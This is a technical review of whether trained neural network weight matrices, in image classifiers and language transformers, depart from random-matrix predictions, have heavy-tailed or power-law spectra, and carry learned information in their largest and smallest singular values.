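If heavier tails mark better training, the weights alone should help predict which models are more accurate. Martin and colleagues tested this on four series of public image classifiers: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and a larger collection of ResNets called ResNet-1K. They computed summaries of each model's weights, averaged over its layers, and compared them with published test accuracies.

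Two of the summaries measure only the size of the weights. The Frobenius norm depends on the sum of all eigenvalues, and the spectral norm depends on the largest one. Weighted alpha also includes the tail exponent. The table gives Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A tau of −1 means that the model with the smaller summary value is more accurate in every pair. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains.

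| Series | Models listed | Tau, Frobenius norm | Tau, spectral norm | Tau, weighted alpha | R², spectral norm | R², weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Weighted alpha has a clear advantage only in ResNet-1K. Ranking the 19 models by weighted alpha puts nine of the 171 pairs in the wrong order (tau = −0.89), compared with 18 for either norm. A fourth summary, which raises every eigenvalue to the power α before adding them up, does about as well (tau = −0.88). In VGG and DenseNet, the spectral norm ranks the models as well as weighted alpha does and has a slightly higher R², so including the tail exponent does not help there.

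The count of six VGG models is probably a mistake, since the study's plots for this series cover eight. The tau of −0.93 fits eight models with one of 28 pairs in the wrong order, but would be impossible with six models unless some were tied.

Perfect rankings of four or five models are not strong evidence. In the series that Martin and colleagues examined layer by layer, the shallowest model is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate, so counting layers might rank them nearly as well. A harder test would compare models of the same size that differ in how well they were trained. Martin and colleagues also report some series with more varied designs, including ShuffleNet and SqueezeNext, where the spectral norm is either unrelated to accuracy or related to it in the wrong direction, but the summaries that include α still track accuracy.

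These results support weighted alpha more than they support the tail exponent itself. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain average of α is worse at predicting trends within a series of good models. They recommend the plain average instead for identifying poorly trained models, because changes in the overall size of the weights do not affect it.

The image example from Martin and colleagues is ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, before and after compression. Compression lowered its accuracy from 91.45 to 91.02 per cent. The earlier trends would predict larger spectral norms in the less accurate network, but its norms were smaller on average. The average α was lower for the original network, as expected. However, two layers of the original had exponents far above 6, while no layer of the compressed network did. Martin and colleagues interpret this as an improvement from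 compression, even though accuracy fell. The example compares only two networks, whose accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, so it cannot settle which measure is better. The researchers report a similar problem with norms in OpenAI's first GPT model.

### Exponents through the layers

An average can hide large differences within a network, so Martin and colleagues also plotted α against depth. These plots include the convolutional layers missing from the 2018 survey.

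In VGG, the exponent α rises steadily from around 2 in the first convolutional layers to about 5 in the last ones, then drops to between 2 and 2.5 in the three large fully connected layers. The rise continues through any added convolutional layers, so deeper VGG models reach higher values of α even though they are more accurate.

The exponent α changes less with depth in ResNet-1K. In the 152-layer version, it stays near 2 through most of the network and rises sharply only near the end. DenseNet's exponents begin to rise after the first few layers and vary much more from one layer to the next, with some as high as 8.

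Martin and colleagues describe the steady profile of the deep ResNet as good "correlation flow". They hypothesise that low, stable exponents mark a network in which information passes easily from layer to layer. The plots are consistent with this but do not measure the information itself. Matrix size might also explain part of the pattern. VGG's convolutional layers widen from 64 channels to 512, so the exponents for the first layers are based on far fewer eigenvalues than those for the last. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing exponents between very different architectures. DenseNet is a good reason for this caution, because it performs well even though its exponents vary erratically between layers.

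### Evidence that most of the spectrum is still random

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) took randomness as the null hypothesis and looked for the parts of a trained weight matrix that deviate from it. Their main example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units. They also analysed larger networks, including AlexNet and VGG.

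They began with the gaps between neighbouring singular values. To compare gaps from different parts of the spectrum, they rescaled the values so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. If the singular values were independent of one another, about 10 per cent of the gaps would be smaller than 0.1. In a random matrix, neighbouring singular values tend to keep apart, and the density of gaps of size s is close to

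P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

Under this formula, fewer than 1 per cent of gaps are smaller than 0.1. Thamm and colleagues ran the test on 22 layers of trained networks, including those from three copies of the main example trained from different random starts. Even after training, none departed significantly from the formula, and the lowest p-value was 0.16.

Gaps measure only the relations between close neighbours, so the group also counted how many rescaled singular values fall into wider intervals. The variance of this count would equal the interval's length if the values were independent, but for a random matrix it grows only logarithmically and is about 1 for an interval of length 20. In the main example, training hardly changed this variance.

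These results and Martin and Mahoney's failure to find a good Marchenko-Pastur fit for AlexNet can both be right. Rescaling the gaps removes the overall shape of the spectrum, which is where a heavy tail would appear. For example, giving the rows of a random matrix very different scales can greatly change the shape of its spectrum without changing the gap statistics. And in a layer with 4096 singular values, a few dozen outliers contribute too few gaps to affect the test. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the fine structure of the bulk is random, but it cannot rule out a heavy tail.

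The singular vectors are more informative about where the learned structure is. In a random matrix, the components of a singular vector with n components follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. Thamm and colleagues tested every vector in a layer of the main example against this distribution. Most passed, especially those with small singular values, but the fit was clearly worse for the largest singular values, which suggests that these directions contain what the layer has learned. Martin and Mahoney had found a similar pattern in their miniature AlexNet, where the vectors of the outliers were concentrated on fewer components than those of the bulk.

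A direction that passes the randomness test may still be useful. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy another network with random weights. Even a perfect copy would look random, because the weights it had to learn were random. They argue that the method works well for image classification because the rule that separates the classes fits into a low-rank matrix, which training adds to the random starting weights. This explanation depends on the data as well as the networks, so it may not apply to text.

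Thamm and colleagues also compared networks whose weights barely moved during training with networks whose weights changed a lot. Only the first kind kept random-looking spectra, but accuracy on new data was highest between the two extremes. This result fits the simpler explanation of the batch-size experiment, that small batches moved the weights further from their starting point. It is also evidence against the idea that more departure from randomness is always better.

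### Whether the tail is a power law

The most direct disagreement is over the shape of the tail. Thamm and colleagues applied the Hill estimator to successive parts of the tail, using windows of 20 eigenvalues. A power law would require the estimates to level off, but in the main example they never do, even though the tail looks reasonably straight on a log-log plot. The group also found no evidence of a power law in most of the other networks, and reached the same conclusion from p-values for the power-law fits.

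The result for the main example does not really conflict with Martin and Mahoney's work, because they trained a very similar network, also with three layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, and classified it as bulk+spikes. The results for larger networks matter more, since those networks should have power-law tails.

The results conflict partly because the two groups asked different questions. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with a few alternatives and reported which fit best, while Thamm and colleagues asked whether the data are compatible with a power law at all. A power law can fit better than the alternatives and still fit poorly.

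Both groups find learned structure among the largest singular values, and neither result depends on the exact shape of the tail. But Martin and Mahoney also make a larger claim, that modern networks have correlations on every size scale. This claim requires a tail with no characteristic scale, such as a power law, rather than a log-normal or a bulk with a few dozen spread-out outliers.

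## Whether language transformers show the same tail

The weight matrices of language transformers depart from the random baseline, as those of image networks do. Some also have upper tails heavier than an exponential, though tests on most individual matrices are inconclusive. There is no good evidence that the tails follow a power law. Writers often use "heavy tails" for all three claims, but each needs different evidence.

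### The weight entries

Some of the earliest detailed measurements come from Conjecture, which examined the five smallest Pythia models. These are now called 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B and 1.4B after their parameter counts, but Conjecture used older names, from 19M to 1.3B. It did not publish results for the three largest models, which have 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, and each has 142 saved copies, 1,000 training steps apart. Conjecture examined the attention-output matrix, the two feed-forward matrices, and the query, key and value matrices, which Pythia stores as one matrix.

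The entries of the feed-forward matrices shifted from a Gaussian towards a logistic distribution within the first few thousand steps, well before those of the query, key and value matrices. But Conjecture found no standard distribution that fitted closely, though the middle of the distribution looked mostly Gaussian.

Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, measured the middle of the weight distribution more precisely in 12 models from the Pythia, OLMo, LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Ding dropped the largest tenth and smallest tenth of the weight magnitudes in each matrix and fitted a Weibull distribution to the rest. Gaussian weights give a shape parameter of about 1.20, and logistic weights would give about 1.16. The medians for the feed-forward matrices lie between 1.186 and 1.204, so the middle of their distribution is close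 to Gaussian. Many query and key matrices depart from the Gaussian value. *WaterSIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three Llama models.

A matrix with nearly Gaussian entries can still have a heavy-tailed spectrum if the entries are correlated, so the distribution of the entries alone does not determine the shape of the spectrum.

### Singular values in Pythia

One way to look for a power law is to plot each singular value against its rank on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line, while a random square matrix gives a curve that is nearly flat at first and then drops steeply. In a random 1000×1000 matrix, the tenth-largest singular value is about 4 per cent smaller than the largest, and the hundredth is about 19 per cent smaller. If the singular values followed a power law with α = 3.5, the tenth would be 37 per cent smaller and the hundredth 60 per cent smaller.

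Conjecture had earlier found a consistent power-law shape in such plots for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The Pythia plots are more mixed. The feed-forward matrices take a similar shape within the first 1,000 steps and change little afterwards. In the combined query, key and value matrix, some layers develop large outliers and a heavier tail, but which layers do so varies with model size. The attention-output matrices stay close to the random shape throughout training.

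A follow-up by Conjecture compared singular values from the 1B model's middle layer with those of matched Gaussian and logistic random matrices, the control described earlier. The trained matrices had many more singular values near zero than the random ones, and a much longer upper tail. These differences were clearest in the feed-forward matrices and the combined query, key and value matrix. The attention-output matrix was much closer to the Gaussian control but still had a small heavy tail.

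The other four model sizes gave similar results. Conjecture also examined a second set of Pythia models, whose training data still contained duplicate documents, and found nearly the same patterns. It checked this by looking at many plots, not with a statistical test.

The excess of small singular values is good evidence that the weights are not purely random, because most of these matrices are rectangular. In the 1B model, the combined query, key and value matrix is 6144×2048. If its entries were independent with standard deviation s, it would have no singular values below about 33s. Martin and Mahoney found near-zero singular values in some rectangular layers of image networks too, so this departure is not specific to language models.

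The upper tail is harder to interpret. The Gaussian and logistic controls are almost the same test in matrices this large, because independent entries of either kind lead to the Marchenko-Pastur law, which has a sharp upper edge. A trained spectrum could extend well past that edge and still fall off exponentially, so a tail longer than the controls' is not necessarily heavy. Conjecture also describes the tail as much heavier than a power law, but this is meaningless without an exponent α, since a power law with a smaller α always has a heavier tail.

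### Likelihood-ratio tests on trained models

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the tests missing from Conjecture's comparison on models including Pythia-1B. Most layers were inconclusive, but the significant results differ between networks. The table shows the number of layers where one distribution fitted significantly better than another, at the 5 per cent level.

| Network | Layers | Power law beats exponential | Exponential beats power law | Log-normal beats power law | Truncated power law beats power law |
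|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (images) | 37 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Vision transformer | 50 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-2 | 49 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 145 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Pythia-1B | 64 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(For ResNet34's truncated power law, the study prints a count of 17, but the percentage beside it corresponds to 14.)

Across the three language models, the power law fits significantly better than the exponential in 26 of 258 layers and significantly worse in three. If the two fitted equally well everywhere, each would appear significantly better in about six or seven layers by chance. The excess for the power law suggests that some of these matrices have tails heavier than an exponential. The counts are closer in the two image networks, where the power law fits significantly better in eight layers and the exponential in six.

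These counts may overstate how often a power law fits better than an exponential. The procedure chooses the cut-off where the power law fits best, then fits the exponential to the same eigenvalues. The exponential might fit better with a cut-off chosen for it.

The tests give no positive support for a power law in particular, since it does not fit significantly better than a log-normal in any of the five networks. In the language models, the log-normal fits clearly better in only three layers, mostly because the tests cannot distinguish the two. A truncated power law fits significantly better than a plain one in 27 layers. This need not contradict heavy-tailed self-regularization theory, since *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* allows for truncation in the heavy-tailed phase.

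GPT-2 and the vision transformer make the fairest comparison between text and images, because both are transformers with 768-dimensional token vectors. Their results are similar: truncating the power law improves the fit in seven of GPT-2's 49 layers and nine of the vision transformer's 50. ResNet34, the only convolutional network, stands out because a log-normal fits better in more than a quarter of its layers. The difference might therefore come from convolution rather than from images. Sample size could also explain part of it, because a convolutional layer can supply many more eigenvalues if the software pools the matrices for all kernel positions.

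### Translation models trained from scratch

The tests above cover only finished models. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* follows three small transformers through 205 epochs (passes through the training data) as they learn to translate English into Chinese. The training data contains about 12.7 million English tokens and 11.1 million Chinese tokens. Each model has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the Chinese one.

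Models T1 and T2 have about 9.6 million parameters each. T1 has three layers in the encoder and three in the decoder, while T2 has two in each. T3 has six layers in each and 19.2 million parameters. All three use 400-dimensional token vectors, so a query, key or value matrix has at most 400 eigenvalues.

The researchers fitted a power law and an exponential to the tail of each query, key and value matrix. They called a matrix significantly heavy-tailed if the power law had the higher likelihood and the p-value was below 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Their table lists three matrices for each model:

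- **T1:** the value and query matrices of the first encoder layer at epoch 50, and the query matrix of the first decoder layer at epoch 153.
- **T2:** the value matrix of the first encoder layer at epoch 50, and the key and query matrices of the first decoder layer at epochs 100 and 200.
- **T3:** the value and query matrices of the first encoder layer and the query matrix of the second, all at epoch 50.

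The test favours the power law in all three models only for the value matrix of the first encoder layer. This is the most convincing result, because many of the others could be due to chance. The three models have 99 query, key and value matrices in total, counting the decoder's attention to the encoder. Even if neither distribution fitted better, a test with a threshold of 0.1 would favour the power law in about five of them at each epoch, and the researchers tested several epochs. Chance is much less likely to single out the same matrix in three separately trained models.

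The researchers plot rather than tabulate the p-values and likelihood ratios for this value matrix over time, and conclude that the matrix is significantly heavy-tailed throughout training. That conclusion seems too strong. After T3's first epoch the fitted α was 9.92, which they take to mean that a heavy tail had not yet formed. They also include the value matrix at epoch 1 among the cases where a log-normal fitted better than a power law.

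The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect the value matrix to be informative. In a one-layer transformer with fixed query and key matrices, the loss is convex in the value matrix, so gradient descent can approach the optimum steadily. This may help explain why the fitted exponent for the value matrix is relatively stable, but convexity alone does not imply a heavy tail.

Most of the 99 matrices do not appear in the table. Their tails are not necessarily light, because a matrix with 400 eigenvalues may have too few in its tail for the test to be decisive. But with so many matrices missing, the study cannot support the broader claim that training gives nearly every layer a heavy tail. It is not strong evidence against that claim either, since Martin and Mahoney made it about large, well-optimised networks and these models are tiny.

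### Three stages of training

The researchers then divided training into three stages, based on the first-layer value matrix's α and the cut-off above which they fitted the power law.

| Stage | Behaviour of the fit | T1 epochs | T2 epochs | T3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | α and the cut-off are high and unstable | 1–25 | 1–27 | 1–24 |
| Stabilisation | α settles around 2.5 and the cut-off near 0.1 | 26–105 | 28–155 | 25–55 |
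| Saturation | The cut-off gradually rises | 150–205 | 200–205 | 100–205 |

The group followed the matrix closely only for epochs 1–55 and for short stretches around epochs 100, 150 and 200. This sampling leaves gaps between the last two stages, so the boundaries are approximate.

In T3, α fell from 9.92 after the first epoch to 2.44 at epoch 50, then rose to 3.13 at epoch 200. The fall is large enough to be convincing. The researchers interpret the later rise as a weakening of the heavy tail, but some of it could come from the fitting, because the cut-off moved up at the same time. A higher cut-off would not change α if the tail were an exact power law, but it would raise α for a log-normal or a truncated power law, even if the spectrum stayed the same.

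*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* also proposes a rule for when to stop training, based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the observed tail and the fitted power law. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the spectrum counts as heavy-tailed if this distance is at most 2/√n. This limit is loose enough that a spectrum can count as heavy-tailed without being close to a power law. For 100 eigenvalues, it allows a gap of 20 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, about twice the gap at which the test recommended by Clauset and colleagues would reject a power law.

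The rule stops training when the distance is furthest below the limit, which happens at epoch 100 for T1 and T2 and epoch 50 for T3. Continuing to epoch 205 reduced the loss by only 1.5 per cent for T1, 1.4 per cent for T2 and 3.9 per cent for T3. The rule may therefore be useful in practice, but many training runs improve slowly near the end, so these small reductions are weak evidence that the spectrum identifies a special point in training.

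### Newer open models

GPT-2 and Pythia are now several years old. Researchers have estimated exponents for many newer open models, but there seem to be no published likelihood-ratio tests of the same kind for them.

The largest survey, *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* by Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), covers up to 499 models. They estimate α by applying the Hill estimator to the upper half of each matrix's eigenvalues, which they treat as the tail. In their main example, Llama 3.1 and its further-trained version, Tulu 3, both have an α of about 2.85, while Llama 2 has a clearly different spectrum.

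With the cut-off at the median, a matrix of pure noise can have an α above or below 2.85, depending on its shape, so that value alone is not evidence of a heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the exponents as a fingerprint to identify related models, which can work whether or not the tail is a power law.

*Exploring and Reshaping the Weight Distribution in LLM* (2025) reports power laws in several open language models, with exceptions. But these power laws describe cosine distances, which depend on the angles between vectors, so they are not evidence about the tail of the spectrum.

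### The three claims compared

The layer counts below come from the likelihood-ratio tests by Mason-Williams and colleagues.

| Claim | Image networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The spectrum departs from the random baseline | Well supported. Martin and Mahoney found departures in nearly every large network, and Thamm and colleagues found learned structure mainly among the largest singular values. | Well supported in Pythia's feed-forward matrices and its combined query, key and value matrices. Conjecture found only a small departure in the attention-output matrices. |
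| The upper tail is heavier than an exponential | Clear in pooled layers of small networks. In single layers of two larger networks, 8 favour a power law, 6 favour an exponential and 73 are inconclusive. | Likely for some matrices. In three models, 26 layers favour a power law, 3 favour an exponential and 229 are inconclusive. |
| The upper tail is a power law | Disputed. It was the best of several fits in 22 of Martin and Mahoney's 32 layers, but a log-normal fits significantly better in 17 of 87 layers and never significantly worse. | Not established. A log-normal fits significantly better in 3 of 258 layers and never significantly worse. |

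## Which transformer matrices depart from randomness, and at which end of the spectrum

A tail exponent describes only the largest eigenvalues of a matrix, and tests on single matrices rarely settle the shape of the tail. Comparing both ends of the spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur law gives clearer results. Staats and colleagues did this for Pythia-410M, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. An earlier version of the study, *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), covered only BERT and Llama. They found that some types of matrix have learned structure at the top of the spectrum, some have it at both ends, and the attention-output matrices have little at either end.

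### Matching outliers to the data

The procedure starts by fitting the Marchenko-Pastur law to each matrix with the variance of its trained entries. This allows for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If training does almost nothing else to a matrix, its weights at time t are

W(t) = e^(−γt) W₀,

where W₀ is the initial matrix and γ is the strength of the decay. All singular values shrink by the same factor, so the spectrum keeps its random shape on a smaller scale. Weight decay has shrunk several of Llama's matrices much more than BERT's.

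Outliers show that the weights are not purely random, but not that they have anything to do with text. To check this, Staats and colleagues ran text through the model and recorded the vector x that enters the layer for each token. From N such vectors they computed the activation covariance matrix

F = (1/N) Σ xxᵀ.

Its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the mean square of the inputs along that direction. The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … of the weight matrix are also input directions, so the two sets can be compared. The overlap of the k-th singular vector with the data is

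Oₖ = maxⱼ |vₖ · fⱼ|.

The printed formula omits the absolute value, which is needed because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. An overlap of 1 means that the layer picks out exactly one of the data's own directions. A random vector would have an overlap of about 0.11 for inputs with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.06 for inputs with 4,096.

The up-projection in BERT's first block (one attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it) is the clearest example. Its spectrum has outliers both above and below the bulk. The singular vectors in these two regions overlap strongly with the data, while those inside the bulk do not. The entries of the vectors also depart from a normal distribution in the same two regions. Thamm and colleagues had used this test for normality on image networks.

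The overlap has two weaknesses as a measure of learning. It treats all eigenvectors of F equally, so a match with a direction along which the inputs hardly vary counts as much as a match with a dominant one. F is also computed without subtracting the average input, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue may mostly point towards that average. In BERT, F has a few enormous eigenvalues, which Staats and colleagues attribute to the positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the text. High overlap therefore shows that the weights are related to the data, but not necessarily to anything about language.

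### Results by matrix type

| Matrix | Outliers above the bulk | Outliers below the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Many, and large | Impossible, since the matrix is square |
| Key | Many, and large | In Llama, where the matrix is rectangular |
| Value | Large in some models and blocks, few in others | In Llama, where the matrix is rectangular |
| Attention-output | Few | Impossible, since the matrix is square |
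| Up-projection | Yes | In BERT, Pythia and Llama |
| Gate-projection (Llama only) | Yes | Yes |
| Down-projection | Yes | In Pythia |

Matrix shape cannot explain the contrast between the attention matrices. The query and attention-output matrices of a model have the same shape, as do its key and value matrices. Yet in BERT and Llama the attention-output matrices rarely have a singular value above 2.5, which is a common value in the query matrices. (On this scale, a freshly initialised square matrix ends at 2.)

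The results for value matrices are less consistent. The early version grouped them with the attention-output matrices because both types had few outliers in BERT and Llama. The later version reports large outliers in value matrices too. In Llama, their overlap with the data also varies with depth and is weaker in block 15 than in block 10.

Staats and colleagues interpret the near-random attention-output matrices as a sign of "lazy" learning, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. That fits Conjecture's finding that these matrices stay close to the random shape in Pythia. But a near-random spectrum rules out only strong, separate patterns, and other measurements show that these matrices have learned something. In block 20 of Llama, the singular vectors of the attention-output matrix depart from randomness at both ends of the spectrum. In block 15 of Pythia, the matrix's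 singular vectors with the largest singular values overlap with the data.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention outputs occupy far fewer dimensions than feed-forward outputs, and traces this to the attention-output matrix, which stretches some directions much more than others. This need not contradict the near-random result, because a matrix with an almost random spectrum could still compress what passes through it. A random square matrix also stretches its directions very unequally, and the weaker half accounts for only 11 per cent of the sum of its squared singular values.

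The outliers appear at different times in Pythia's training. Staats and colleagues found that small singular values become informative mainly in the later stages. At the end of training, the down-projection in block 10 overlaps with the data at the low end of the spectrum, but the one in block 15 does not, and so resembles the block 10 matrix from earlier in training. The attention-output matrix shows the same relationship between the blocks. Its largest singular vectors overlap with the data in the finished block 15, but in block 10 they do so only at earlier steps. The block 10 matrix therefore seems to have had a learned pattern at the top of its spectrum and then lost it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it barely changed during training.

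### Deleting one tenth of the singular values

Overlap with the data does not prove that a model uses a direction, so Staats and colleagues tested the effect of deleting parts of the spectrum in Pythia. They ranked the singular values of each matrix by size and divided them into tenths. Then they chose one matrix type, set one tenth of the singular values to zero in every block, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

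Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity considerably for every matrix type. For the query, key and value matrices, deleting tenths further down the spectrum did steadily less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect. For the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle. The published version reports that, for language models generally, deleting the singular values that depart from the random prediction raises perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk.

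It may seem odd that a direction the layer barely stretches can matter more than one it stretches a lot. The explanation is that the damage also depends on the inputs. Deleting the singular value σₖ changes the layer's output by σₖ(vₖ · x) in size, and the mean square of this change is

σₖ² vₖᵀFvₖ.

In the earlier 3072×768 example, the bulk begins at 0.55. If the matrix also has a singular value of 0.3, and the inputs' mean square along its direction is 25 times that along a typical direction, deleting it changes the output by 0.09 × 25 = 2.25 units. Deleting a typical direction with a singular value of 1.0 changes the output by 1 unit. A small singular value can therefore matter a great deal when the inputs are large along its direction. In the published version, Staats and colleagues also built a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors with small singular values can carry more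 information than those with larger ones.

Reducing the weight on a strong input component might be more useful than ignoring it. A component much larger than the rest could overwhelm them in the feed-forward layer. Reducing its weight limits this effect while still letting the layer use the component.

A drop in accuracy after deleting singular values does not prove that those values hold learned information, as Staats and colleagues found with small image networks. They trained a classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The ordinary version reached 53 per cent accuracy. For the other, they rescaled the output layer so that training needed only tiny changes to the weights, and it reached 44 per cent with weights close to their random starting values. Deleting the smallest 20 per cent of the singular values hardly affected the ordinary network but significantly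 reduced the accuracy of the near-random one.

A further test froze the first two layers of a similar network at their random starting values and trained only the rest. This network reached 46 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for the fully trained version. Singular values were then deleted from the first two layers of each network until 80 per cent of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached about 50 per cent accuracy, while the frozen one fell to random guessing. The frozen network's later layers had adapted to the fine details of the random weights, so it needed those weights even though they contained no learned information.

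Showing that small singular values in Pythia are informative therefore requires both kinds of evidence. The overlap connects the corresponding directions to the data, and the deletion shows that the model relies on them.

### Why low outliers need rectangular matrices

In a square matrix, the random bulk of singular values starts at zero, so a weakened direction can fall below the bulk only in a rectangular matrix. Staats and colleagues give this as the reason small singular values carry information in non-square layers.

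This explains well where low outliers can occur, but small singular values are sometimes informative in square matrices too. In block 5 of Llama, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values overlap with the data in the square query matrix and every other matrix type except attention-output. In BERT's key matrices, which are also square, the vectors with smaller singular values depart clearly from randomness. However, in a random 4096×4096 matrix, an input direction becomes the one with the smallest singular value only if training weakens it to well below 1/64 of its normal strength. Even then, the spectrum looks ordinary, and the change is visible only in the singular vectors.

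The source of a low outlier also depends on which side of the matrix is longer. Up-projections and gate-projections widen their input, so the input is the shorter side and a weakened input direction produces a low outlier. Pythia's down-projection and Llama's key and value matrices narrow their input, so weakening an input direction has no visible effect on the spectrum. A low outlier in these matrices must come from a weakened output direction. Weakened input directions do not explain why the right singular vectors of Pythia's down-projection overlap with the data at the low end.

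### Fine-tuning BERT

Researchers disagreed about whether small singular values matter. Hsu and colleagues reported in 2022 that compressed models need them, while others improved language models by deleting them. Staats and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task, explained the difference.

They tested this with BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the largest tenth reduced accuracy to near random guessing in both cases. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the spread of five training runs, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. In the published version of the paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

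The researchers found a similar result when they shrank the model by removing groups of eigenvectors of the activation covariance matrix instead of singular values. The group with the smallest eigenvalues did not matter when removed before fine-tuning, but when removed afterwards it mattered more than three of the groups with larger eigenvalues.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through directions with small singular values. They found some direct support for this in BERT, where fine-tuning barely changes the spectra but slightly changes the randomness of the singular vectors, mostly those with small and intermediate singular values.

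An equally simple explanation is that fine-tuning repairs the damage. A model that loses part of its weights before fine-tuning can adjust the remaining ones to compensate, but a model that loses them afterwards cannot. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning again, would help separate the explanations. If accuracy recovered fully, those singular values would not have held anything irreplaceable. The Pythia results rule out the strongest form of the claim, that small singular values matter only after fine-tuning, because deleting them damaged a model that had not been fine-tuned.

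The BERT experiment only partly reconciles the earlier pruning results. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned before compressing, as in the experiment's second version. The researchers who saw improvements from deletion did no further fine-tuning, a case that neither version covers.

The effect of deleting small singular values also depends on the task. Deleting them from BERT's key matrices reduced accuracy on WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but not on BoolQ, even though their vectors were clearly not random. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small project on a compact version of BERT, found that the smallest singular values are critical early in fine-tuning and less so after longer training. If this holds more widely, the size of the effect depends on when fine-tuning stops.

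Staats and colleagues warn that pruning an aligned model, one trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, might remove the alignment. That is possible, but they measured only accuracy on language tasks, not alignment.

### Is this a difference from image networks?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2024), in *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, examined feed-forward and convolutional image networks and found significant departures from randomness only in the largest singular values. They used much the same tests as those applied to language models, so the method is unlikely to explain the different results. The difference could come from the data, the size of the networks or the shape of their matrices.

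Parameter count alone does not explain why BERT has outliers at the low end of the spectrum and the image network VGG16 does not, since BERT has about 110 million parameters and VGG16 has about 138 million. The comparison with the small CIFAR-10 classifiers is less clear, because they had little data and little training, and in Pythia the low end became informative only late in training.

The shapes of the matrices explain more of the difference. Two of the three hidden layers in the CIFAR-10 classifiers are square, and the rectangular layers of larger image networks mostly narrow their input. The first fully connected layer of AlexNet turns 9,216 inputs into 4,096 outputs, and a flattened 3×3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels has nine inputs for each output. In square and narrowing layers, a weakened input direction leaves no low outlier. Few layers in these networks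 widen their input as a transformer's up-projection does, so even if they weakened input directions exactly as BERT does, the effect would be much less visible in their singular values.

But shape cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia's down-projection and Llama's key and value matrices also map their input to fewer dimensions and still have low outliers. The low end of image model spectra is not always random either. Martin and Mahoney found near-zero singular values in some rectangular layers, but they did not compare the singular vectors with the activations, so these values may or may not be informative.

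A vision transformer would be the best test of whether the architecture or the text is responsible. The base-size model has the same 768-dimensional token vectors and 3072×768 up-projections as BERT, but it learns from images. Low outliers that overlap with the data would show that the architecture is responsible, while a clean lower edge would point to text. There seems to be no published comparison. For now, the evidence supports a difference between transformers and older image networks better than a difference between text and images.

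### Query-key products in single attention heads

The spectra of the query and key matrices do not determine how an attention layer compares tokens, because it always uses the two together. For token vectors x and y, a single head computes the match

xᵀW_QᵀW_K y,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's own parts of the query and key matrices. In the smallest GPT-2, the product W_QᵀW_K is a 768×768 matrix, but at most 64 of its singular values are nonzero. *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025) computes them without forming the large matrix. If W_Q = U_Q S_Q V_Qᵀ, and similarly for W_K, they are the singular values of the 64×64 matrix

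S_Q U_Qᵀ U_K S_K.

The product's spectrum therefore depends on the singular values of both matrices and on how well the strong directions of the queries align with those of the keys, so two matrices with ordinary-looking spectra can have a product with a very uneven one.

The Marchenko-Pastur law is the wrong baseline here, because the entries of a product of two random matrices are not independent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida make the same objection to using the law for attention scores in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a preliminary analysis of several model families, simulates the product of two random matrices instead. The resulting spectrum extends somewhat beyond the range the law gives for a single matrix, so anyone using the law would mistake a few random eigenvalues for learned ones.

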